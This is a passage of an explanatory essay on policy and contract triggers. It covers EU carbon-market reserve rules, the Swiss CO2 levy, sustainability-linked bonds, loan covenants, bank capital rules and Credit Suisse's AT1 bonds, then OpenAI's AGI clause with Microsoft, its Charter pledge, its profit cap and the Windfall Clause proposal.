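If a coal plant closes now, companies save more allowances, the EU cancels more and total emissions fall. Announcing now that the plant will close later raises total emissions, because companies expect to need fewer allowances in the future, so they save fewer now and the EU cancels fewer. If companies expect allowances to be scarce later, they save more and total emissions fall.

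The size of the effect depends on η, a measure of how hard it is to cut emissions in the first period compared with the second. A one-tonne cut in demand now lowers total emissions by δη/(η + 1 − δ). The same cut, announced now for the second period, raises them by δ/(η + 1 − δ). If δ is a half and cuts are equally hard in both periods, closing a plant that emits 300 tonnes now lowers total emissions by 100 tonnes, while announcing now that it will close in the second period raises them by 100 tonnes.

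In *Green Deal policies could raise emissions*, published in Economic Policy, Gerlagh and colleagues then fitted a year-by-year model to the European market under the 2018 rules. For policies announced in 2020, a one-tonne cut in demand in 2040 still reduced total emissions by about 0.3 tonnes, but the same cut in 2050 raised them by more than 0.8 tonnes. These figures depend on how far ahead companies plan and on rules that the EU has since changed, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

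Governments can correct the problem by cancelling allowances when they announce a future cut. Germany has done this for some closed plants, but the latest official count includes only 514,000 such allowances, which is tiny for a market of this size. Gerlagh and colleagues would prefer a rule that cancels more allowances when the price is low, because a low price can reflect weak demand expected in the future, while the surplus reflects only what companies have saved so far.

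The surplus can also mislead in the other direction. Companies save allowances when they expect a shortage, which adds to the surplus and makes the EU withdraw more, worsening the shortage. Perino, Willner and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Market Stability Reserve* that the reserve stabilises the market in some circumstances and destabilises it in others. Both problems arise because the trigger is the number of unused allowances, which is easy to measure but can be high either because allowances are too plentiful or because companies fear a shortage.

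### Pressure to loosen the reserve

EU legislators temporarily doubled the reserve's withdrawal rate to 24 per cent. *COVID-19 Tests the Market Stability Reserve* notes that the rate was due to return to 12 per cent from 2024. In 2023 legislators kept the reserve stricter than planned by extending the higher rate to 2030.

By early 2026, European industry was complaining about energy costs, and war in Iran had pushed up oil and gas prices. Carbon costs made up about 11 per cent of electricity bills on average, and some politicians wanted to severely weaken or suspend the carbon market, according to Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* (2026). EU leaders asked the Commission in March to find ways to lower energy costs. On 1 April, without a separate impact assessment, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances.

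The Commission argued that the old surplus was gone and that the EU would need a larger stock of allowances to release when they became scarce after the mid-2030s. It also acknowledged that further cancellation would raise prices now and later. *Shooting blanks* (2026), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, called cancellation the main source of the reserve's power and argued that the market still had a massive surplus. Part of the disagreement was about what the reserve is for. Keeping allowances that can return to the market helps against future price spikes, but it does less than cancellation to limit total emissions.

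National governments and the European Parliament agreed on a compromise on 20 October that would continue cancellation, but only above 700 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to the vote-tracking site Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026, and the withdrawals already announced add about 247 million during the year. The EU would cancel all 247 million on 1 January 2027 under the old limit, but none if the new limit is in force by then.

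A broader proposal of 17 July would loosen the formula further. From 2028 the withdrawal rate would fall to 12 per cent, so a surplus of 1,200 million allowances would lead to a withdrawal of 144 million instead of 288 million. The reserve's thresholds would shrink by 4 per cent a year from 2029 to match a smaller market, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). The overall cap would fall more slowly after 2030, so the EU could keep issuing allowances into the 2040s instead of stopping around 2039. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) presents the package as a way to relieve industry while still meeting the EU's 2040 climate target. *Out of balance* (2026), by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, warns that a higher cap could weaken the price signal and prolong the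 use of fossil fuels. EU leaders want an agreement by the end of March 2027.

Politicians were able to weaken the formula, but only by passing a new law. The Commission could not end cancellation by itself, and the European Parliament and the Council, whose consent it needed, kept a weaker version. The old rule applied until they adopted the change, so the EU cancelled another 270 million allowances in January 2026.

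### The Swiss levy reaches its ceiling

Switzerland used much simpler arithmetic. Its levy on heating oil, gas and coal started at 12 francs per tonne of CO2 in 2008 and reached 36 francs in 2010. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* provided for the next four increases.

| Date of increase | Year measured | Emissions limits, as a share of 1990, and the levy if exceeded | Levy that followed |
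|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 2012 | 79%: 60 francs | 60 francs |
| January 2016 | 2014 | 76%: 72 francs; 78%: 84 francs | 84 francs |
| January 2018 | 2016 | 73%: 96 francs; 76%: 120 francs | 96 francs |
| January 2022 | 2020 | 67%: 120 francs | 120 francs |

Switzerland missed the target at each of these steps. In 2014 it also exceeded the higher limit, so the levy rose straight to 84 francs. In 2016 it missed by less, and the levy rose to 96 francs instead of 120 (Climate Action Tracker, 2022). The last miss was narrow. Swissinfo reported that emissions from heating fuels fell by only 1 per cent in 2020 despite a mild winter, while emissions from petrol, which the levy does not cover, fell by 8 per cent during the pandemic.

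The trigger depended on the whole country's emissions, so no household or fuel importer could manipulate it by hiding how much it was able to cut. For the same reason, nobody could avoid an increase by cutting their own emissions, so the threat of a higher levy gave individuals little extra reason to act before the increase took effect. Since the country kept missing its targets, no increase was large enough to bring emissions down to the next limit on time.

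The levy's design limited opposition. At 120 francs a tonne, the levy adds about 32 centimes to a litre of heating oil, but the government returns about two-thirds of the revenue to households and businesses. Some energy-intensive companies can get the levy refunded if they commit to cutting their emissions. The increases were also smaller than many of the budget cuts that the US Congress cancelled, and companies could anticipate them.

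In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have allowed the levy to rise as high as 210 francs. The ceiling stayed at 120 francs, so once the levy reached that level, the clause could not raise it further.

Parliament extended parts of the old law to the end of 2024 to avoid a gap. In June 2023, 59 per cent of voters approved a separate law that commits Switzerland to net zero emissions by 2050 and provides 2 billion francs over ten years to help people replace fossil-fuel and electric heating. A revised CO2 law took effect in January 2025. It relies more on subsidies and leaves the maximum levy unchanged. The environment office's *CO2 levy for businesses* still gives the rate as 120 francs, which is the maximum, so a missed target cannot raise it unless parliament first lifts the ceiling.

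## Triggers in financial contracts: bond step-ups, loan covenants and bank capital

A company that writes a trigger into a bond or loan normally needs its investors' agreement to change it, while a legislature can amend its own rules. Banks face triggers both in law and in contracts with bondholders.

### A bond that costs more after a missed target

A sustainability-linked bond pays investors more interest if the company that issued it misses an environmental or social target. The contract names the target, an observation date (when the result is measured) and a step-up (the increase in the coupon, the bond's regular interest payment). *Pricing of sustainability linked bonds* (Feldhütter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company can spend the borrowed money on anything. The proceeds of green bonds, by contrast, have to go to green projects.

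The Italian electricity company Enel has issued more of these bonds than any other company. It had aimed to emit no more than 148 grams of CO2 equivalent for each kilowatt-hour it generated in 2023, but it emitted 160. In April 2024 Enel announced that the coupons on ten bonds would rise by a quarter of a percentage point. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that the ten bonds made up about a third of the €29.5 billion Enel had raised through bonds of this kind.

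Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports that five of the bonds, worth €5.75 billion, had paid between zero and 0.5 per cent, and that the missed target also affected dollar notes worth $4.75 billion. An extra quarter of a point on the euro bonds costs €14.4 million a year, and the dollar notes bring the annual total to about €25 million. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* puts the total cost at up to €96 million if all the bonds run to maturity. Enel's ordinary profit in 2023 was about €6.5 billion.

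After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies burn more coal than planned. This gave Enel an excuse, but it still paid the step-up on its bonds, and GlobalCapital noted that it had not tried to avoid paying. Enel's bondholders had a contract they could enforce, as Microsoft has with OpenAI.

The step-up made Enel pay more interest if it missed the target, but did not oblige it to emit less. It worked like the penalty for using a trade treaty's escape clause, and the penalty could be very low. Enel had also linked a €13.5 billion credit line to the same target, and missing it raised the interest rate on that line by only five basis points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That is €6.75 million a year if Enel borrows the whole amount.

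The money also goes to bondholders, who were not harmed by the extra emissions. On the day of Enel's announcement, a bond tied to the missed target outperformed a comparable Enel bond without the link. Because bondholders collect the penalty, they have little reason to help the company avoid it.

### Weak targets, late tests and early repayment

A company can make the penalty smaller without changing the headline figure of 25 basis points. It can choose a target it expects to meet, set the observation date near the end of the bond's life, or include a call option that lets it repay the bond early, possibly before the higher coupon has cost it much.

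Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, compared sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. Investors accepted a yield about 9 basis points lower on the linked bonds, although this discount shrank over time. On average, the companies saved more than the largest penalty they could have owed.

Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for ten years and saves 9 basis points a year, or €9 million in total. If it misses its target at the end of year seven, it pays an extra €2.5 million in each of the last three years, or €7.5 million, and still comes out €1.5 million ahead. If the test came at the end of year three instead, the penalty would be €17.5 million and the company would lose €8.5 million. The company might pay no penalty at all if it could call the bond at the end of year seven. In a later version of their paper, Kölbel and Lambillon call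 this a "free lunch" for some issuers and report a larger discount for bonds with a call option.

Other researchers doubt that companies save more in interest than they risk paying in penalties. Feldhütter and colleagues estimate a discount of only one or two basis points, which in this example would save €1 million to €2 million, well below the penalty. Lefournier (2023) argues in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that changing the size, timing or probability of the step-up can do little to lower a company's borrowing costs. He thinks the problem is instead that neither the company nor its investors want a large step-up.

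Evidence from the contracts gives the sceptics some support. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a World Bank working paper, found that bonds with step-ups were more likely to have late target dates and call options. Larger penalties tended to come with later dates, so a step-up that looked tougher often applied for less time. Call options appeared mainly in bonds from companies with weak credit ratings, which often include them for ordinary financial reasons. But Ul Haq and Doumbia also found that companies with high CO2 emissions, whose targets matter most, were more likely to use these loopholes.

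However, in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) found that companies cut emissions about seven percentage points a year faster than others after issuing a sustainability-linked bond. A penalty of 25 basis points alone is too small to explain that difference. Companies that already planned to cut emissions had the most reason to issue the bonds, so at least part of the difference probably reflects which companies chose to issue them.

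The World Bank's *Saving sustainability-linked bonds* reports that companies had issued $226.6 billion of these bonds by the end of March 2023, but that first-quarter sales were 17 per cent lower than a year earlier. *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2025), by the energy-finance research institute IEEFA, describes issuance as still falling two years later. Enel remained a leading issuer even after it missed a target and paid the penalty.

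### Loan covenants and the lenders who dropped them

Lenders used triggers long before environmental investors did. A covenant is a borrower's promise in a loan agreement about its conduct or finances. A maintenance covenant requires the borrower to pass a financial test regularly, usually every quarter.

A company with debts of €400 million and annual earnings of €100 million meets a covenant that limits debt to five times earnings, because its ratio is four. If earnings fall to €75 million, the ratio rises to 5.3 and the company is in breach, even if it has never missed a payment. The lender may then demand its money back, but it usually waives the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or stricter terms. The covenant is therefore a reopener, and an unusually strong one, because the lender can call in the loan if the talks fail. Griffin, Nini and Smith, in *Losing Control?*,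 call such covenants "tripwires" because they let lenders step in before a borrower stops paying.

A covenant-lite loan has no maintenance covenant. It may still have tests that apply when the borrower takes certain actions, such as taking on more debt or paying a dividend, but a borrower does not breach them just because its business is deteriorating. Many borrowers with covenant-lite loans also have a separate credit line with a springing covenant, which applies only when they have drawn more than a set share of the line. With a €100 million line and a threshold of 40 per cent, a company that has drawn €39 million faces no test, however bad its results. If it has drawn €45 million, it can avoid the test by repaying €6 million just before the quarter ends. The covenant does apply to some troubled companies, because they tend to draw on their credit lines when cash runs short. But usually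 only the credit line's lenders can enforce it, and they may have lent far less than the lenders of the covenant-lite loan.

In 2007, about a quarter of new leveraged loans (loans to companies that already had a lot of debt) in the United States were covenant-lite. Such loans almost disappeared during the financial crisis but made up about nine-tenths of the market by the early 2020s, a change that no law required or forbade.

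Competition among lenders is the obvious explanation. Even if every lender would prefer all loans to have maintenance covenants, a lender that insists on one can lose the deal to another that doesn't. Private equity firms, which arrange many of these loans for companies they own, can easily play lenders off against each other. The timing fits, since covenants returned when lenders were scarce and vanished when they were plentiful. The way the loans are held has also changed. Tung (2022) contrasts traditional bank lending, in which the bank monitored the borrower and used breaches to influence how it was run, with newer markets in which banks sell loans to investment funds. A bank that is about to sell a loan has less reason to insist on a covenant that would protect the next owner.

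Competing lenders left covenants out of new loans, without anyone having to override those in existing loans. This is the most direct evidence that competition can remove a protective trigger.

### Fewer false alarms

Loosening a covenant can also improve it, by reducing false alarms. Griffin, Nini and Smith found in *Losing Control?* (2023) that the share of American public companies reporting a covenant violation each year fell by roughly 70 per cent between 1997 and 2019. They conclude that lenders became more willing to give up early detection of some troubled borrowers in exchange for fewer violations by borrowers that were not in trouble.

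An invented example shows the trade-off. Of 100 borrowers, 10 are heading for serious trouble.

| | Troubled borrowers caught | Healthy borrowers caught by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Strict covenant | 8 of 10 | 20 of 90 |
| Loose covenant | 5 of 10 | 4 of 90 |

The loose covenant avoids 16 false alarms but misses three more troubled borrowers. It is better if a missed case costs less than about 5.3 times (16/3) as much as a false alarm, which costs the parties fees and wasted negotiation. This may well be true of a corporate loan, where the lender can often recover much of its money after a default, but it would not be true of a danger that did far more damage if missed.

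The three economists have changed their minds about why covenant violations fell. An early abstract, *Losing Control*, reports a fall from over 12 per cent of companies in 1997 to under 5 per cent in 2016. It rules out a change in the mix of public companies, the growing supply of credit and the rise of institutional lenders as causes. By 2023 they attributed the fall mostly to a change in the mix of companies. If different kinds of companies now borrow, and strict tests are less useful for them, looser covenants need not mean that lenders became less careful. Public companies with ordinary bank loans are also a different group from the heavily indebted companies that take covenant-lite loans. The case for blaming competition is therefore stronger for covenant-lite lending than for the general decline in violations.

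### Bank capital and the late warning

In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, but their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. The law uses several capital ratios. The easiest to understand is total capital as a share of assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

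| Category | Ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8–10% | Some limits on how the bank can attract deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators must go further, for example by making the bank raise capital or merge |
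| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

Prompt corrective action had its first severe test after 2007. More than 300 banks failed, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Every bank that went through the procedure and then failed caused a loss to the fund. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

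Regulators mostly did what the law required. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that they had applied the rules appropriately, and blamed the reliance on capital ratios and the speed of the economic collapse. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* summarises the same criticism, that capital falls later than other indicators of a bank's health.

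The delay comes from the accounting rules of the time, under which banks recorded a loss only once it was probable. A bank with $100 million of loans to property developers and $11 million of capital has a ratio of 11 per cent. If house sales stop and the loans will eventually lose $9 million, the ratio might still stay near 11 per cent for months. When the bank finally records the loss, it has $2 million of capital and $91 million of loans, and the ratio drops to 2.2 per cent. The bank falls from the top category almost to the bottom, skipping the categories in between, where the early measures were supposed to help.

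GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers. Rapid growth and heavy lending to one industry could serve as triggers, though both would also flag banks that turn out to be healthy.

### Why a share price makes an awkward trigger

A bank's share price reacts to bad news within minutes, long before its accounts do, so after 2008 some economists proposed using the share price as the trigger for contingent convertible bonds. These bonds turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble, which reduces its debts without help from taxpayers. In some versions the bond is written off instead, and its holders get nothing.

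A share-price trigger is difficult to design because investors set the share price partly by guessing whether the bonds will convert. Sundaresan and Wang (2015) argued in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* that several share prices, or none, might then be consistent with the facts.

Suppose a bank has n shares and owes F on convertible bonds, which turn into m new shares if the share price is K or less. Let A be the value of the bank's assets after it has paid all its other debts. Without conversion, each share is worth (A − F)/n. After conversion, the bank no longer owes F but has n + m shares, so each is worth A/(n + m).

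Say there are 100 million shares, the bonds are worth €100 million and the trigger is a price of €5.

| New shares (m) | Value of A | Price without conversion | Price with conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | €650 million | €5.50 | €4.64 | Both prices are possible |
| 10 million | €580 million | €4.80 | €5.27 | Neither price is possible |

In the first row, if investors expect no conversion, the price is €5.50, which is above the €5 trigger, so the bonds do not convert. If they expect conversion, the price is €4.64 and the bonds convert. A speculator who could briefly push the price below €5 would bring about the lower price, and could profit from having bet on it. In the second row, a price of €4.80 requires the bonds to convert, but conversion raises the price to €5.27, which is above the trigger, so they should not have converted.

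Both problems disappear if mK = F, which here means issuing 20 million new shares. At the trigger price, those shares are worth exactly what the bank owed on the bonds, so conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. But Sundaresan and Wang point out that such a bond therefore cannot punish managers for taking too much risk.

In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error that invalidates the main theorem behind the general result. They also built a model in which a single price exists under some terms that the theorem had excluded. When shares trade continuously, investors can see a conversion coming and adjust the price gradually. The arithmetic above still holds if the test happens at a single moment.

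### Credit Suisse

The contingent bonds that banks have actually issued trigger when the bank's capital ratio falls to a set level. Most also have a second trigger, a regulator's judgement that the bank is no longer viable. Credit Suisse had about 16.5 billion francs of these bonds outstanding, known as Additional Tier 1 or AT1 bonds. Their numerical trigger was a core capital ratio of 7 per cent for some bonds and lower for others.

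Credit Suisse's capital ratio was 14.1 per cent at the end of 2022, but customers had withdrawn 138 billion francs of deposits in the previous three months. A bank can report plenty of capital and still run out of cash, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. On 19 March the government amended an emergency ordinance to let the financial regulator, FINMA, order a bank to write off its Additional Tier 1 bonds, and FINMA gave the order the same day. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

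The numerical trigger had failed in much the same way as the American capital ratios, but this time the authorities imposed the response anyway. That may have helped save the bank. It also gave bondholders a strong argument that they had lost their money under a rule written that day, and about 3,000 of them appealed.

In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court agreed with the bondholders in a lead case. It found that the viability trigger had not been met either, because Credit Suisse had enough capital and the state support had provided cash without adding to that capital (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). FINMA and UBS had argued that the contract's conditions were satisfied. The court also found no adequate legal basis for FINMA's order and considered the emergency provision unconstitutional. It revoked the order but has not decided whether the write-off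 must be reversed.

FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal, as did UBS. The Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling while the appeals are pending, so the bonds remain worthless, according to Lindemann Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. In March 2026 the court refused three investors access to confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026)). A New York appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland in July (Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026)). Investors have given notice of at least five disputes under investment treaties, according to DLA Piper (2025).

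Two other rulings may favour the authorities. The Supreme Court held, in a case brought by a former shareholder, that the conditions for emergency powers had existed in March 2023, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). In October 2026 it upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. Neither case was decided on the terms of the bonds. The bondholders' case was still pending on 22 October, more than three and a half years after the write-off, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

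## OpenAI's early conditional promises: the AGI clause, the stop-and-assist pledge and the profit cap

The Credit Suisse bonds had a numerical trigger. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, tied two early promises to a trigger nobody knew how to measure, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human work. In 2018 it pledged to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first. In 2019 it reserved the right to cut off its main partner, Microsoft, once AGI arrived, and capped the profits its investors could make. AGI seemed far off and OpenAI earned almost nothing, so these promises barely constrained it at the time.

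### What Microsoft stood to lose

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under the contract, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access by determining that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder, the clause was meant to keep a world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI.

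OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which work counts, or whether a system has to do the work in real companies or only in tests. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought the real test would be world GDP growing by 10 per cent a year, about three times its usual rate. These two events could easily be years apart. OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework avoids this ambiguity by setting thresholds for particular abilities, such as finding security flaws.

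When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a financial test called "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* puts that sum at around $100 billion for the early investors, including $92 billion for Microsoft. The AI only had to be able to earn the money, and Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether it could.

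Applying the financial test required a forecast, even though a sum of money looks more precise than "most economically valuable work". OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so anyone who applied the test would have had to guess future prices, costs and competition. American budget officials faced the same difficulty with projected deficits. Profit is also a poor measure of danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon might earn far less than a harmless one that handled insurance claims. The test did reassure Microsoft that its exclusive rights would last until OpenAI could pay it in full.

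### How the AGI clause became a calendar

A right to cut off a partner when a specified event occurs costs that partner more as the event becomes more likely. If Microsoft's licence was worth $50 billion (an invented figure) and there was a 1 per cent chance that AGI would end it, the clause had an expected cost to Microsoft of $500 million. At 30 per cent, the expected cost was $15 billion.

By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, possibly to sell shares to the public, and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld it and asked OpenAI to drop the AGI clause. OpenAI refused. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was within sight, which Nadella dismissed as hype. One compromise under discussion would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold. OpenAI could in turn threaten to declare AGI, but doing so would probably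 bring a long lawsuit from the company that supplied much of its computing power.

OpenAI and Microsoft settled in October 2025. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and fixed dates replaced much of the AGI clause (Microsoft, 2025). An amendment in April 2026, which both companies announced in matching statements, replaced more of it (Microsoft, 2026).

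| What Microsoft had | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None: the licence is non-exclusive and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |
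| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The panel improved the measurement, since OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft by wrongly declaring AGI. But the panel could act only after a declaration, so it offered no protection if OpenAI reached AGI and didn't announce it.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April they made the revenue payments independent of technical progress. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI condition had ended. They are clearly right about payments and exclusive rights, but the April statements don't mention the panel or the research methods, so part of the clause may still apply. At most, it would end Microsoft's access to those methods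 somewhat before the end of 2030. Under the October terms, Microsoft would still keep the models' architecture and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

OpenAI never declared AGI, so the clause was never triggered. It did influence the bargaining, because Microsoft wanted it removed badly enough to hold up the restructuring. But the two companies could rewrite the clause whenever that suited both, and the public, which it was supposed to benefit, had no say. Moore and Hart identified this weakness in contracts generally. By 2026 both companies wanted predictable terms. Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which needed freedom to sell through other cloud providers, and Microsoft got a revenue share that no AGI declaration could stop.

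### A promise to help whoever was ahead

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

Most promises that depend on a competitor's progress let a party loosen its limits when a rival pulls ahead, as the naval treaties did. OpenAI instead pledged to stop competing with a careful rival that pulled ahead and start assisting it. If two careful developers were racing and the one behind kept such a pledge, the leader would have the other's help and no longer have its main reason to hurry.

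The Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It doesn't say who would estimate that chance. If OpenAI put a rival's chance at 40 per cent and the rival put it at 60, the trigger would be met only on the rival's estimate. A good estimate would also require knowing about the rival's unreleased models, which the rival has little reason to share with a competitor.

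The Charter also does not explain whose values a "value-aligned" project must share, or whether "assisting" means giving advice or handing over staff and computers. The pledge is harder still to apply in a close race. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55 per cent chance, it is unclear whether the rival is close to building AGI "before we do". Yet a close race would be the most dangerous kind, and the one in which the pledge would be most useful.

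OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the stop-and-assist pledge as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) leaves it out. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the Charter and could imply a pause, but it has no trigger and no promise to stop competing. Altman also reserves the right to change the principles and promises to be open about when and why.

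Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026 with the pledge intact, so the pledge's status is unclear. In November, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*.

Some critics think the pledge should already have taken effect. An essay summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that OpenAI should give up the race to Anthropic, because Anthropic's safety-focused culture and its method of training models on written principles make it the kind of project the Charter describes. That argument leaves out the other half of the condition, which is that the project must come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not close, or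 that OpenAI is closer, and the Charter provides no way to settle the matter.

OpenAI's own statements make this reply harder to defend. In 2025 Altman told Microsoft that AGI was within sight, which strengthened his position in their negotiations. But if OpenAI was close, a rival with models of similar ability was probably close too. The company therefore had a reason to describe AGI as near to Microsoft and as distant when anyone brought up the Charter.

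### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed far more money for computing than donors would give. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the earliest investors), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to remove the incentive to capture value without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

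The cap could have had little such effect for a long time. An investor who put in $10 million could make $1 billion before it applied, and until then would want OpenAI to grow as fast as any other investor would. Microsoft's limit was tighter. According to GeekWire, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. A footnote showed the figure rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025, so the cap was already loosening before it was abolished. Four such increases would bring the figure to about $191 billion.

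OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 replaced capped returns with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, then worth roughly $135 billion. Nadella later acknowledged in court that Microsoft's stake was larger than the nonprofit's, and defended it as the reward for a large risk (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

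How much this matters depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If it were worth $2 trillion and Microsoft still owned 27 per cent, the stake would be worth $540 billion, nearly three times the $191 billion limit. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar once all investors had reached their caps, but now it has to share that money with other shareholders.

One argument for the change is that the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps might never have paid anything, whereas its shares were immediately worth a great deal. In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman also argued that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. Investors who could buy uncapped shares in a rival had less reason to accept a cap, just as companies that could borrow without covenants had less reason to accept them. But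 the cap was supposed to restrain OpenAI when its potential profits became enormous, which was also when it needed the most capital.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a gentler limit, under which an AI company would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The rates work like income tax bands, except that the bands are set as shares of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

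| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part it must donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The bands then begin at $268 billion, $2.68 trillion and $26.8 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

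Once OpenAI's investors reached their profit cap, they would have received nothing from further profit. Under the Windfall Clause, a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it still gains by earning more and has less reason to evade the rule. O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted signatories to remain competitive with companies that did not sign. The profit bands scale with world output, so inflation and ordinary growth would not gradually pull smaller companies into them.

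The clause is cheap to sign because a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards would face an expected cost of $649 million in 2019, discounting at 10 per cent a year. (The same assumptions seem to give about $1.1 billion, but either sum is small for a large technology company.) They compare this with share options, which a board can properly grant when they are worth little, even if they later pay the holder billions. The low initial cost should make it easier for directors to justify signing. But a company that does earn a windfall would owe hundreds of times more than the cost it accepted, and would have a strong reason to look for a way out.

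O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might use accounting tricks or contractual loopholes. One such trick would be to split the business. If the company in the example became two that each earned $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20 per cent band. Each would owe 1 per cent of $2.232 trillion, and together they would pay about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. A workable clause would have to count affiliated companies as one.

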